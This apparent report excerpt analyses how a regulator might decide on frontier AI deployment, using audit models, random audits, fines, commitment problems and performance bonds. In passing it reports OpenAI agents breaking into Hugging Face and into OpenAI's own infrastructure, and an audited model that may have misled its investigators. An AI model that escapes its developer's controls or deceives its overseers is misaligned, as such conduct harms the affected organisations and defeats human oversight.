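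This result supports deciding before deployment instead of relying on penalties afterwards. But it measures welfare by society's beliefs, so if the regulator is the one who is wrong, direct control enforces the regulator's mistake. It also takes the AI system as given. In the earlier version by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), developers also choose how innovative a system to build, and testing with approval doesn't guarantee that they choose well.

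Disagreement about ability also differs from the disagreement in the model, where the developer's optimism contains no information. A real developer has seen its own logs and knows which tools its engineers have finished, so its confidence is some evidence of its ability. The regulator should ask what that confidence is based on and adjust its own estimate to reflect the answer.

### Deciding with a range of priors

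Sometimes a regulator can't get its prior down to one number. Suppose it asks five advisers, and four say 0.50 and one says 0.90.

With the perfect audit, the window runs from 0.20 to 0.98. Every adviser's figure is inside it, so the regulator should audit and doesn't need to settle the argument first. A good audit has the underrated benefit of widening the window, which leaves people less to agree on beforehand.

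With the imperfect audit, the window starts at 0.61 and the advisers' priors fall on both sides of that value, so the regulator needs a rule for choosing. The table shows what each choice would yield if the lowest or the highest prior were right. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available at that prior.

| Choice | Payoff at 0.50 | Payoff at 0.90 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
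|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −40 | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Audit | −2 | 5.2 | −2 | 2 |

A regulator that averages its advisers' estimates gets 0.58, just under the window, and blocks deployment. One that picks the choice with the best worst case also blocks. One that minimizes its largest regret audits, because the regret would be 2 for an unnecessary audit and 5.2 for wrongly skipping one.

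Each of these rules has a weakness. Under the worst-case rule, a single pessimist can block any developer. Averaging depends on who is invited onto the panel. The regret rule depends only on the extremes, so agreement among four of the five advisers doesn't affect the result. None is clearly right, but the regulator should say which one it uses. Otherwise it can pick whichever gives the answer it already wanted.

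A regulator that is merely unsure of its own prior doesn't have this problem. If it thinks 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 are equally likely to be right, it can use their average, 0.70. For a single decision, every payoff in the calculation is linear in p, so the expected payoffs depend only on the average.

### What the benefit and the loss include

B and L both measure deployment against what would happen if the regulator blocked it. If customers can switch to a rival model that is nearly as good, B is small, even if the developer would lose a lot of revenue. L is likewise smaller if other models could do the same harm. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do what worried the government in June 2026, taking Fable 5 off the market prevented less harm than it seemed to.

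Lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that never appear. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) cite a working paper on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It estimates that the law drove about a third of apps out of the Google Play store and reduced the value users got from the app market by about a third. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention that heavy regulation could help foreign competitors catch up. Some people would include this possible strategic loss in B and others would not, so a regulator should state its choice.

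L combines the probability and severity of serious harm, minus any good the deployment does anyway. The probability is usually harder to estimate. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving several AI forecasting models read-only access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of precisely defined events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. In one example, a developer deploys a future model without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse, and the event is an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people within a year. This forecast is close to what a regulator needs for L because it assumes that the safeguards are missing. Comparing it with a second forecast that assumes the safeguards work would show how much they reduce the risk.

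Abaluck intends the forecasts to trigger regulation, but says they need to be validated first. In the data he presents, the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven expert forecasters. Nobody can check a forecast of a million deaths against a track record, so he suggests testing the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and smaller security incidents. Good results there would be encouraging, but accuracy about release dates may not carry over to biological attacks.

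L also depends on how much of the harm the regulator can stop after deployment. Suppose 30 of the 90 is lost at once and the other 60 builds up steadily over the model's time on the market. If the regulator would discover the problem and withdraw the model halfway through that time, L falls to 60. Approving and blocking then tie at 0.86 instead of 0.90, and the imperfect audit's window moves down from 0.61–0.96 to 0.53–0.95.

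The regulator should not count too much on stopping harm early. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing a system ends its effects, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for one that has helped someone make a pathogen. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once someone has copied them. Someone also has to notice the harm, and a developer that can't enforce its controls may be bad at that. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between the start of the main activity and the internal alert.

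### What an audit costs

The best-known cost figure for outside scrutiny of a frontier developer comes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face case, which METR estimates used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running AI models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no other payment. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They had AI agents read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

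TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) uses the figure in the debate over whether verifying AI is affordable. That August, California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent organizations to test frontier models. But $400,000 is the price of the computing alone. It leaves out

- the investigators' salaries, including their work off site;
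- the time of OpenAI's staff, nine of whom the investigators interviewed in some depth, while others assembled the data;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike;
- any delay, since the investigation came after the incident and no product launch was waiting for it.

The figure may be too high in one respect, because it is the price a customer would pay for the credits. Running the models probably cost OpenAI less.

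The investigation also didn't assess whether OpenAI could now contain its agents. METR looked at what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. An audit of containment would have had to start with OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, both of which were out of scope.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed estimates of staff time. It gives a range for each part of an AI audit, as of early 2024, in a future where the risks turn out to be serious. Its figures for checking a company's governance and cybersecurity, the two parts closest to an audit of ability, add up to very roughly 20 to 75 person-weeks. At an assumed $5,000 per person-week including overheads, that is $100,000 to $375,000. Its estimates for expert attempts to make a model misbehave are far higher,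 at 10 to 100 people for a month.

Delay could easily cost more than all of this. Suppose a model brings its benefit of 10 evenly over 50 weeks, until a better one replaces it. Each week of waiting then loses 0.2, so a five-week audit loses 1, which is half of c in the running example. Only deployments that go ahead lose anything by waiting, so this overstates the cost of auditing developers that are likely to fail. Older kinds of review can take much longer. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 US government report on environmental impact statements, which cost between $250,000 and $2 million each. The statements took an average of 1,675 days, by which time most AI models would be obsolete.

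The audit's cost also includes the risk of a leak, because each outsider with access to confidential information is another way for it to get out. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the key was on a researcher's personal server, where a login check had silently stopped working. METR had also mistakenly put sensitive model data into a database that a bug could have exposed. It found no evidence that anyone took sensitive information in either case, and the stolen key worked only for publicly available models. Still, METR is one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, so the risk at other evaluators is probably not negligible. If a leak had a 1% chance of happening and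 would do half as much harm as an unable developer, it would add 0.45 to c.

These figures also help check whether c = 2 is plausible. If B were worth $1 billion, c would be $200 million, 500 times METR's computing bill. Fees and computing would be far less than that, so delay and leaks would have to make up nearly all of it. A quick and secure audit might therefore cost much less than in the running example.

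Stein and colleagues also compare auditing across nine existing regimes, including aviation, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They measure the cost of verification by how invasive the checks have to be, from document reviews to on-site inspections and trials in real use. They rate this cost high for aviation and medical software, and expect it to be medium or high for advanced AI. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where verification is costly, the information is sensitive, and the possible harm to outsiders is large and uncertain. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly checks the auditors.

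This association across nine cases doesn't prove that costly audits need public auditors, and Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure which regimes work well. Still, it suggests that a government planning such audits should budget for its own staff. Scaled to the size of the AI industry in 2024, the aviation regime would need 600 to 900 people and the medical device regime 100 to 200.

### Whether automation will make audits cheaper

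O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI itself will lower the cost of complying with AI regulation. AI agents could test models for weaknesses, watch for security incidents and write the reports that regulators require. They generally disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but agree that falling costs would make the choice less painful. They suggest laws that take effect only once compliance is cheap enough. In their example, a rule about dangerous models would apply once a tool can identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. They acknowledge that the harmful capability could arrive before the tool does.

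Some costs won't fall. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that AI agents can't guard a data center, replace human judgment that a rule requires, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

METR's staff say they could not have covered as much material in the time they had for their investigation without AI. But one of their AI agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Newer models may be more reliable, but an auditor would have to check that before relying on them.

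So automation may reduce the cost of an audit but raise its false pass rate. Suppose it halves c from 2 to 1 but raises f from 0.10 to 0.15. The bottom of the window then rises from 0.61 to 0.64. The cheaper audit is still the better choice for developers with a prior above about 0.78, but below that the regulator should pay for the more accurate one.

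## Setting an audit rule that developers will anticipate

So far we have assumed that the regulator deals with one developer at a time and that the developer behaves as if no audit were coming. Real developers will learn the regulator's rule, or guess it from a few cases, before they apply for approval. This can help the regulator, because a developer that knows it can't enforce its controls may not apply if it expects an auditor to find out. But once the threat of an audit has kept such developers away, the regulator has little reason to keep auditing, and developers can anticipate that too.

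### Which claims to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) gives the basic model. An investor puts money into a firm, and only the firm knows how well its project did. An audit would show the investor the result without error, but it uses up resources. The two sides agree beforehand when an audit will take place and what the firm will pay in each case.

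Without an audit, the firm will pay the smallest amount the contract allows. So the payment has to be the same in every unaudited case, and the firm can pay less only by submitting to an audit. The best contract of this kind looks like an ordinary bond. Say the firm owes 100. If the project brings in 130 or 300, the firm pays 100 without an audit. If the project brings in 60, the firm declares bankruptcy, is audited and pays less.

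*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that sets a firm's prices. The firm knows more about its costs than the regulator and reports them before the regulator sets prices. An audit reveals the firm's actual costs, and the regulator can order a refund to consumers if the firm misreported. The best policy is to audit firms that report high costs and order the refund when their actual costs are lower than the report implied.

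In both models, the auditor checks the claim that someone could profit from faking, which is poor results in one and high costs in the other. For an AI developer, that is the claim that it can enforce its safety controls. Every applicant for approval makes this claim, so the regulator can't save money by auditing only unusual reports. Refunds don't carry over well either, because a refund puts customers roughly back where they would have been, and nothing comparable is available after a catastrophe.

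### Checking at random

Even if every developer makes the same claim, a regulator can avoid auditing them all by choosing at random which ones to audit. In Townsend's example, a project has two possible results, and the original contract requires an audit of every firm that reports the bad one. A firm that lied and was audited would be left with nothing, which is enough to keep firms honest even if an audit is a little less than certain, and each skipped audit saves its cost. Townsend calls this a major criticism of his simpler scheme, which doesn't use random audits.

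The same result holds for income tax. A government wants to redistribute income but can verify what a person earns only by paying for an audit. Under very general conditions, its best policy is to audit some tax returns at random and reward the taxpayers found to have told the truth. Like a penalty, the reward widens the gap between what honest and dishonest people can expect from an audit.

Random checks work only if a liar has something to lose. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study what happens when a liar has nothing to lose. In one of their examples, a government has one hospital to place and several towns want it. Each town knows how much good the hospital would do there. The government can check any town's claim at a cost, and the check is always right. But it can't pay or fine the towns, so the worst it can do to a town that lied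 is put the hospital somewhere else.

Under the best rule, the government picks a favored town and a threshold. If no other town claims a value above the threshold, after subtracting the cost of checking it, the favored town gets the hospital and the government checks nobody. Otherwise the government checks the town with the highest claim, and that town gets the hospital if the claim is true. The favored town has no reason to lie, because its claim matters only when the government will check the winner.

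The threshold depends on the cost of a check. Suppose the value of a hospital in each town is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and a check costs 0.2. The paper's formula then gives a threshold of 1.8, so the favored town wins without a check only if a hospital would have very little value in any of the other towns. All else equal, the government should favor a town that is expensive to check, because it checks the favored town least often.

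A regulator can usually approve one developer's AI model for deployment without refusing another's, so the favored-agent rule fits approvals less well than it would fit, say, several developers competing for the only place in a government testing program. But the model behind the rule also has an implication for approvals. If the only penalty for a false claim is losing what was claimed, the regulator has to check nearly everyone who would benefit from making one.

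### How many applicants to audit

Suppose that 90% of developers are able and each one knows whether it is. The audit is perfect and costs 2, as before. An able developer always applies. An unable developer that applies gains G = 10 if the regulator approves it and loses F = 40 if an audit catches it. One that doesn't apply gets nothing. G and F are the developer's own gain and loss, and can differ from society's benefit B and loss L. We treat F as a fine, which transfers money without changing society's total.

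The regulator audits a share *a* of applicants at random and approves the rest. An unable developer can expect

(1 − a)G − aF

from applying. This falls to zero when a = G/(G + F), which is 10/50, or 20%. A regulator that audits slightly more than 20% of applicants therefore deters every unable developer that knows it is unable.

Only able developers are then left, and society gets

p(B − ac) = 0.9 × (10 − 0.2 × 2) = 8.64

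per developer. If everyone applied and the regulator audited everyone, society would get 7, the figure from the one-developer calculation. Even if a promise to audit everyone kept the unable developers away, the payoff would only reach 7.2, because the regulator would spend 2 on every able one.

Deterrence also changes which developers are worth auditing. In the one-developer calculation, a developer with a prior of 0.10 should be blocked without an audit. Under the 20% rule, a group in which only one developer in ten can enforce its controls still brings society 0.96 per developer, because the other nine don't apply. The bottom of the audit window drops to zero, and the top rises from 0.98 to above 0.99.

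The rule works even with an unreliable audit, as long as the regulator audits more applicants. With a false pass rate of 0.1, the regulator has to audit 22% of applicants instead of 20% to have the same deterrent effect. With a false pass rate of 0.5, it has to audit 40%. An audit that missed half of the unable developers was nearly useless in the one-developer calculation, but it is useful here because its purpose is to deter them from applying, and a fine of 40 can do that even if they aren't certain to be caught.

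### Why the regulator stops auditing

The figure of 8.64 depends on commitment, meaning the regulator can bind itself to keep auditing even when an audit is no longer worth its cost. Under the rule, only able developers apply, so each audit costs 2 and finds nothing wrong. After a year or two of clean results, a sensible official with a tight budget would move the auditors to other work, and unable developers would notice and start to apply.

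If the regulator can't commit to an audit rule, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which some developers that can't enforce their safety controls apply and the regulator audits some applicants. If none of these developers applied, the regulator wouldn't audit. But if it didn't audit, they would all apply, and it would then want to audit every applicant.

Let *y* be the share of unable developers that apply. The regulator is willing to audit some applicants and wave others through only if both choices are equally good. That happens when the harm an average audit prevents equals its cost:

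(1 − p)yL/(p + (1 − p)y) = c.

Solving for y gives

y = pc/((1 − p)(L − c)) = 1.8/8.8 ≈ 0.20.

About 20% of unable developers apply, and they make up 2.2% of applicants. For an unable developer to be equally willing to apply or stay away, the audit rate has to be G/(G + F), which is also 20%. The application rate among unable developers and the audit rate are this close only by coincidence.

Approving everyone and auditing everyone are now equally good for the regulator, so the payoff is easy to find:

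pB − (1 − p)yL = 9 − 1.84 ≈ 7.16.

The lack of commitment increases society's loss by 1.48 per developer. The audit rate is 20% in both cases, so almost all of the increase comes from unable developers that apply and go undetected, rather than from extra auditing.

A regulator that can't commit to an audit rule in advance still does slightly better than one that audits everyone when everyone applies, so even a weak threat of an audit has some value. But if fewer than about 2% of developers were unable to enforce their safety controls, this regulator would never audit, and every unable developer would apply.

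### Why larger fines may not help

Raising the fine doesn't change the share of unable developers that apply, because F doesn't appear in the formula for y. If F rises from 40 to 90, an unable developer has more to fear from each audit, so the regulator can audit less before applying becomes attractive. The audit rate falls from 20% to 10%, more unable developers get through, and the harm they do cancels out the savings on audits.

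| Case | Audit rate | Unable developers that apply, without commitment | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 40, c = 2 | 20% | 20% | 7.16 | 8.64 |
| F falls to 10 | 50% | 20% | 7.16 | 8.10 |
| F rises to 90 | 10% | 20% | 7.16 | 8.82 |
| c halves to 1 | 20% | 10% | 8.09 | 8.82 |
| c doubles to 4 | 20% | 42% | 5.23 | 8.28 |

Among developers that can't enforce their safety controls, the share that applies settles at the level where an audit is just worth its cost to the regulator. Cheaper audits lower that share, so a regulator that can't commit to an audit rule should focus on making audits cheaper. A regulator that can commit also benefits from higher fines.

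*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a setting where one AI model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. The solver gets some reward for a persuasive wrong answer, and the auditor gives up some reward for each audit. In the mixed equilibrium, the solver's penalty determines how often the auditor checks, while the auditor's incentives determine how often the solver behaves well. Stronger penalties reduce misbehavior at first, but the auditor then has less reason to audit.

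Agarwal and colleagues also find that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so the two models may not settle there. They address this with a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training, which cut hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52% in their experiments. A government can't change its fines that often. If regulators and developers also adjust slowly, the likely result is a cycle in which audits lapse during quiet years and return after an incident.

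### Making the rule binding

The best evidence on how much commitment is worth in practice comes from tax enforcement. Di Porto fits a model of strategic auditing to Italian data and compares current enforcement, which has no central commitment, with a simulated policy that binds the authorities. The difference measures what tax authorities lose by deciding each audit on its merits. Nobody has comparable data for AI developers, since hardly any have been audited on whether they can enforce their safety controls.

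The closest AI example is a theoretical model of data deletion in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Privacy laws let people demand that a company remove their data, including its influence on trained models. Removing that influence makes the models slightly worse, so companies are tempted to do it half-heartedly. The paper compares an auditor that keeps the intensity of its inspections secret with one that announces it first. In the model, both the auditor and the company do better with the announcement, even though secrecy seems to give the auditor an advantage. This is because announcing the plan lets the auditor influence what the company does, instead of only responding to what it expects the company to do.

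A regulator should therefore publish its audit rate but not the names of the developers it will audit. But announcing a rate isn't enough if the regulator can quietly ignore it. Legislation could fix the rate and set aside money that the regulator can spend only on audits. The regulator could also draw lots in public, so that anyone can see when it skips an audit.

A further difficulty is that frontier AI has so few developers. With 12 applications a year and a 20% chance of auditing each, an honest lottery has a 7% chance of selecting nobody. In such a year, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the regulator had run the lottery or given up on auditing. A fixed quota, such as 3 audits for every 12 applications, is much easier to check. But if applications arrive one at a time and the regulator has used up its quota by June, developers who apply in July know they won't be audited. The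 regulator could avoid this by reviewing applications in batches, though that would cause some delay.

A shortage of auditors also limits the audit rate. If the regulator can manage only 2 audits for 12 applicants, the rate is 17%, which is too low to deter anyone when F is 40. Deterrence at that rate requires F to be at least 50. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a related problem in which an official hands out shares of a good and can check only a few recipients. The best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to how much each recipient gets, so the official makes up for limited checking partly by reducing what people can gain by lying.

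Approving a smaller deployment first could give AI developers less to gain by lying. If a limited release halves G to 5 and leaves F at 40, the necessary audit rate drops to 11%. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms whose activities expose households to risk. In one version of his model, the government relies on the firms' own reports, backed by a capped penalty and random audits that it has legally committed to carry out. Giving firms more freedom means more auditing is needed to keep their reports honest, so expensive audits justify tighter limits on the activity. A smaller release also delays some of the benefit to society, so the saving on audits has to be large enough to justify the delay.

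Another way to commit to an audit rule is to let someone else set it. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can get the full benefit of commitment in tax enforcement by handing audit policy to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. A government that keeps the decision can't do as well, even if it binds itself to the same totals. The scheme has to be chosen carefully, because a manager paid for each developer found unable to enforce its controls would stop auditing once deterrence worked.

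### Developers that don't know they are unable

All of this assumes that developers know when they can't enforce their safety controls. The accidental training mistakes at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that they often won't, and a developer that believes it can enforce its controls has no reason to stay away.

Let *q* be the chance a developer gives to its own ability. It will apply as long as

G − (1 − q)a(G + F) > 0.

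A developer that is certain it cannot enforce its controls will not apply if the audit rate is 20%. One that thinks it has a 50% chance of being able to enforce them will not apply if the rate is above 40%. One that puts its chance above 80% will apply even if an audit is certain, unless F is larger than 40.

The regulator has to catch these developers, because it can't frighten them off. Suppose a share *m* of unable developers are sincerely mistaken and always apply, while the rest know the truth. Auditing 20% of applicants then gives society

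8.64 − 7.24m,

because four out of five mistaken developers get through. Auditing everyone gives 7.2 − 0.2m. The two are equal when m is about 0.20. If more than a fifth of unable developers are mistaken about themselves, the regulator should audit every applicant, and no rate in between does better.

That seems a low bar for frontier AI, because a developer can easily overlook a gap in its own controls. The case for auditing only some applicants is strongest for controls that developers can easily test themselves, because a developer that makes a false claim about such a control probably knows it is false. For complicated controls that nobody has tried under pressure, the regulator should assume that many developers who can't enforce them sincerely believe they can.

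### How large the penalty can fairly be

The example assigns a loss of 40, four times the possible gain, to a developer that cannot enforce its controls, even if it did nothing wrong. A company may have tried hard to enforce a control and fallen short, which is not an offense. If it says so openly, as Anthropic did about the nationality rule, a fine would punish it for being honest.

A regulator can fairly punish a false claim if the developer knew it was false or took no reasonable steps to find out. The application form therefore has to contain a definite statement, because a court cannot determine whether a vague assurance about taking safety seriously is false. For example, the developer could state that it has tested a named control on every route to the model.

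Without any fine, F is whatever else the developer loses by failing, which may include the money it spent on the application, its reputation with customers, and the time it must wait before applying again. If these losses add up to 5, the regulator has to audit 67% of applicants, and its payoff with commitment is 7.80. With F at zero, it has to audit everyone, much like the government in the hospital example. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the case in between, where the winner of a prize faces a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many competitors, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds some of those below it, and draws the winner at random. A competitor that admits to a low value can still win, so it has less reason to lie. A safety regulator could hardly copy that part,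 since it would have to approve some developers that had admitted they were unable to enforce their safety controls.

Moderate penalties achieve most of what large ones do. With commitment, raising F from 0 to 10 adds 0.90 to society's payoff, raising it from 10 to 40 adds another 0.54, and raising it from 40 to 90 adds only 0.18. A legislature that finds a fine of four times the gain too harsh could set one equal to the gain, and society's payoff would still be well above what it gets from auditing everyone.

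Able developers are also penalized when the audit makes mistakes. The imperfect audit in the running example fails 10% of able developers and passes 10% of unable ones. With the penalty F at 40 and an audit rate of 22%, about one able applicant in 45 fails, loses the approval worth 10, and incurs the penalty. An able developer loses 1.1 on average, so able developers still apply, and society's payoff with commitment is 8.40.

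If the regulator raises F and cuts the audit rate to match, the average cost to able developers stays at 1.1, but fewer of them bear it and each loses much more. With F at 490, about one able applicant in 450 would lose 500. Large companies may tolerate that risk, but an auditor's error could bankrupt a small one. If the regulator raises F without auditing less, the average cost rises too. When it audits every applicant with the imperfect audit, a fine of more than 90 keeps even able developers from applying, and society loses the benefit of their models.

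If the rule deters every developer that can't enforce its safety controls, then every developer that fails the audit can enforce them. The regulator knows this but must still penalize those that fail, because the penalty wouldn't deter anyone if the regulator forgave failures. Few officials would want to defend such a penalty in court.

This becomes easier if a developer that fails an audit can demand a second one by a different team, and pays the fine only if it fails both. If the two audits make independent mistakes, an able developer fails both 1% of the time. An unable one fails both 81% of the time, so the regulator has to raise the audit rate from 22% to 25%. The chance that an able applicant wrongly loses its approval drops from about 1 in 45 to 1 in 400, and society's payoff rises slightly, from 8.40 to 8.49. The gain would be smaller if both teams relied on the same incomplete logs.

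### When enforcement is expensive

The approval game assumes that the regulator wants what society wants. One group of researchers using evolutionary game theory drops that assumption and treats regulators as another self-interested party. In their models, users, developers and regulators each choose between two strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs spread as others imitate them.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), the original version, models users who adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers who build it safely or cut corners, and regulators who enforce the rules or don't. In the model, trustworthy AI requires regulators to have an incentive to do their job. The government could provide one by rewarding regulators that perform well, which produces some safe development and some trust as long as the AI isn't too risky for users. Users could also provide one by adopting AI only where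 regulators have a good record, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model with a regulator that earns 4 whenever users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales. Enforcement costs either 0.5 or 5. If users adopt AI regardless and developers comply, the regulator earns 4 by doing nothing and 3.5 by enforcing at the lower cost. It therefore does nothing even when enforcement costs little, which is the commitment problem again. A bonus for catching unsafe developers doesn't solve this, because the regulator can't earn it when all developers comply.

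If users adopt only where regulators enforce, the regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing otherwise. At the high cost, it would lose 1 by enforcing, so it doesn't enforce and users don't adopt. Conditional trust therefore replaces commitment only when enforcement costs less than the regulator gains from adoption.

Buscemi and colleagues then had AI agents play the three roles. In single-round games, conditional trust led agents running on GPT-4o to show more trust, enforcement and safe development, while agents running on Mistral Large showed little trust. The result is weak evidence about how real regulators would behave, because it differs between the two models and both are now outdated.

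Conditional trust also requires users to keep paying attention. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner's behavior less often, and models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. It warns that the incentives on both sides can let AI companies shift more and more risk onto users. Users who check less often after a run of good experiences are in the same position as the regulator that stops auditing after a run of clean results.

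Most users don't know how well a regulator does its job, so someone has to tell them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model, who can pay to investigate or guess instead. When they investigate developers and report accurately, developers build safe systems even if the regulator does nothing, because users reject unsafe ones. But this also removes the regulator's reason to act. In that version of the model, there is no stable outcome in which everyone, including the regulator, does their job, however little enforcement costs. When commentators investigate regulators instead, such an outcome is possible, again provided that the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on enforcement.

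Investigating is also costly for commentators. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, a commentator loses 1 unit of reputation for a wrong report, and all users follow the reports. If an investigation costs 0.5 units, any reputational reward for being right makes investigating better than guessing. If it costs 5, the reward has to exceed 9. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the cost of investigating is a key factor in whether regulators regulate and developers comply, and they recommend that both be more open.

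For these controls, investigating regulators is more promising for journalists than investigating developers. A reporter can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but would find it much harder to learn whether a developer can sort its users by nationality or contain its own agents. A reporter can find out with a phone call whether the regulator carried out the 3 audits it promised, and a regulator that expects the call has a reason to keep auditing even after the threat of audits has made developers comply.

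## Getting developers to reveal their ability without a full audit

Auditing even a fraction of applicants takes skilled auditors and a regulator that keeps its promises. If developers know whether they can enforce their safety controls, the regulator may be able to find out more easily. It can offer terms that only a developer with this ability would accept, or ask for a demonstration that only such a developer could give.

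### Performance bonds

A performance bond is money that a developer deposits before deployment and loses if one of its controls visibly fails. Builders and government contractors have long used similar bonds. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) lists such arrangements in several industries and proposes one for AI agents, in which escrow and collateral would cover jobs that an agent gets wrong.

Suppose an able developer has a 2% chance of a visible control failure over the life of a deployment, and an unable one has a 30% chance. These figures are invented. As before, approval is worth G = 10 to either developer. With a bond of D, an able developer applies if

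0.02D < G, so D < 500,

and an unable one stays away if

0.30D > G, so D > 33.

Any bond between about 33 and 500 therefore attracts able developers and deters unable ones. If 90% of developers are able, society gets 9 per developer, compared with 8.64 from random audits backed by a fine of 40.

The bond can be much smaller than the damage it is meant to prevent, because it only has to outweigh what the developer gains from approval. If the whole expected loss of 90 comes from control failures, each failure at an unable developer does about 300 in damage, and a bond of 40 would cover less than a seventh of that.

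A very large bond is a bad idea even for able developers, because it ties up money they could use for something else. If that costs them 5% of the bond, the workable range shrinks to between 29 and 143.

### Developers that can't pay

These figures assume that the developer pays in advance. If it only promises to pay, it can't lose more than it owns. An unable developer with assets of 20 expects to lose 0.30 × 20 = 6, so it applies however large the promised payment is. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains it with oil drilling, where a small company could risk environmental damage it couldn't pay for because bankruptcy would wipe out what it owed.

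In 2001, Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' record hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

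This is good evidence that making firms put up money can drive out those that can't control their risks. But Texas insurers could set premiums using each driller's safety history, and AI developers have no comparable history. Suppose an insurer backs a bond of 100 but can't tell able developers from unable ones. If 90% of its customers are able, it breaks even at a premium of 4.8. An unable developer will pay 4.8 for an approval worth 10, so the bond no longer deters it. The insurer could check its customers first, but that check would be an audit that someone has to pay for.

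Catastrophe bonds have the same weakness. Investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for extreme AI risks that traditional insurance can't handle, and argues that they would push developers towards tougher safety standards. The bonds could raise far more money than a small developer owns. Whether they improve safety depends on whether investors can charge more to developers that can't enforce their safety controls.

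Regulators also tend to set bonds too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared US states' bonds for oil and gas wells with the cost of plugging abandoned ones, and found that the bonds didn't cover the average cost in 11 of 13 states. It recommends varying the bond with features that affect the cost, such as a well's depth. For an AI deployment, the equivalent is to vary the bond with the developer's gain from approval, because a fixed bond of 40 stops deterring developers who can't enforce their controls once approval is worth more than 12 to them.

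A company can also pass a risky asset to someone with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners of low-revenue wells were especially likely to transfer them to lower-revenue firms, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could likewise release a model through a subsidiary with few assets. A cash deposit prevents this if the regulator ties it to the model's approval and keeps it when the model is transferred.

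### Failures that nobody sees

A developer loses its bond only if the regulator learns of the failure. Suppose the 2% and 30% are the chances of any control failure, and that some failures are never discovered.

| Share of failures that come to light | Visible failures, able | Visible failures, unable | Bonds that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 30% | 33–500 |
| Half | 1% | 15% | 67–1,000 |
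| 90% at able developers, 10% at unable ones | 1.8% | 3% | 333–556 |
| 90% at able developers, 5% at unable ones | 1.8% | 1.5% | None |

If half of all failures stay hidden at both kinds of developer, the regulator can double the bond. It has a much bigger problem if unable developers are also worse at noticing their own failures, which seems likely. In the last row, able developers are more likely to lose the bond than unable ones, so any bond large enough to deter unable developers also deters able ones.

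Bonds are therefore best suited to failures that harm someone who will report them. For example, Hugging Face found and disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. But a nationality check that lets in the wrong users may have no victim to report it.

A bond also gives developers a reason to hide failures they notice. The regulator can weaken that incentive by taking less of the bond when a developer reports its own failures. Suppose the bond is 100 and outsiders would discover 40% of concealed failures. Concealing a failure then costs the developer 40 on average, so it will report the failure if the regulator takes only 35 for doing so. A developer that can't enforce its controls and reports all its failures expects to lose 0.30 × 35 = 10.5, which is still just enough to keep it from applying.

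### A choice of regulatory tracks

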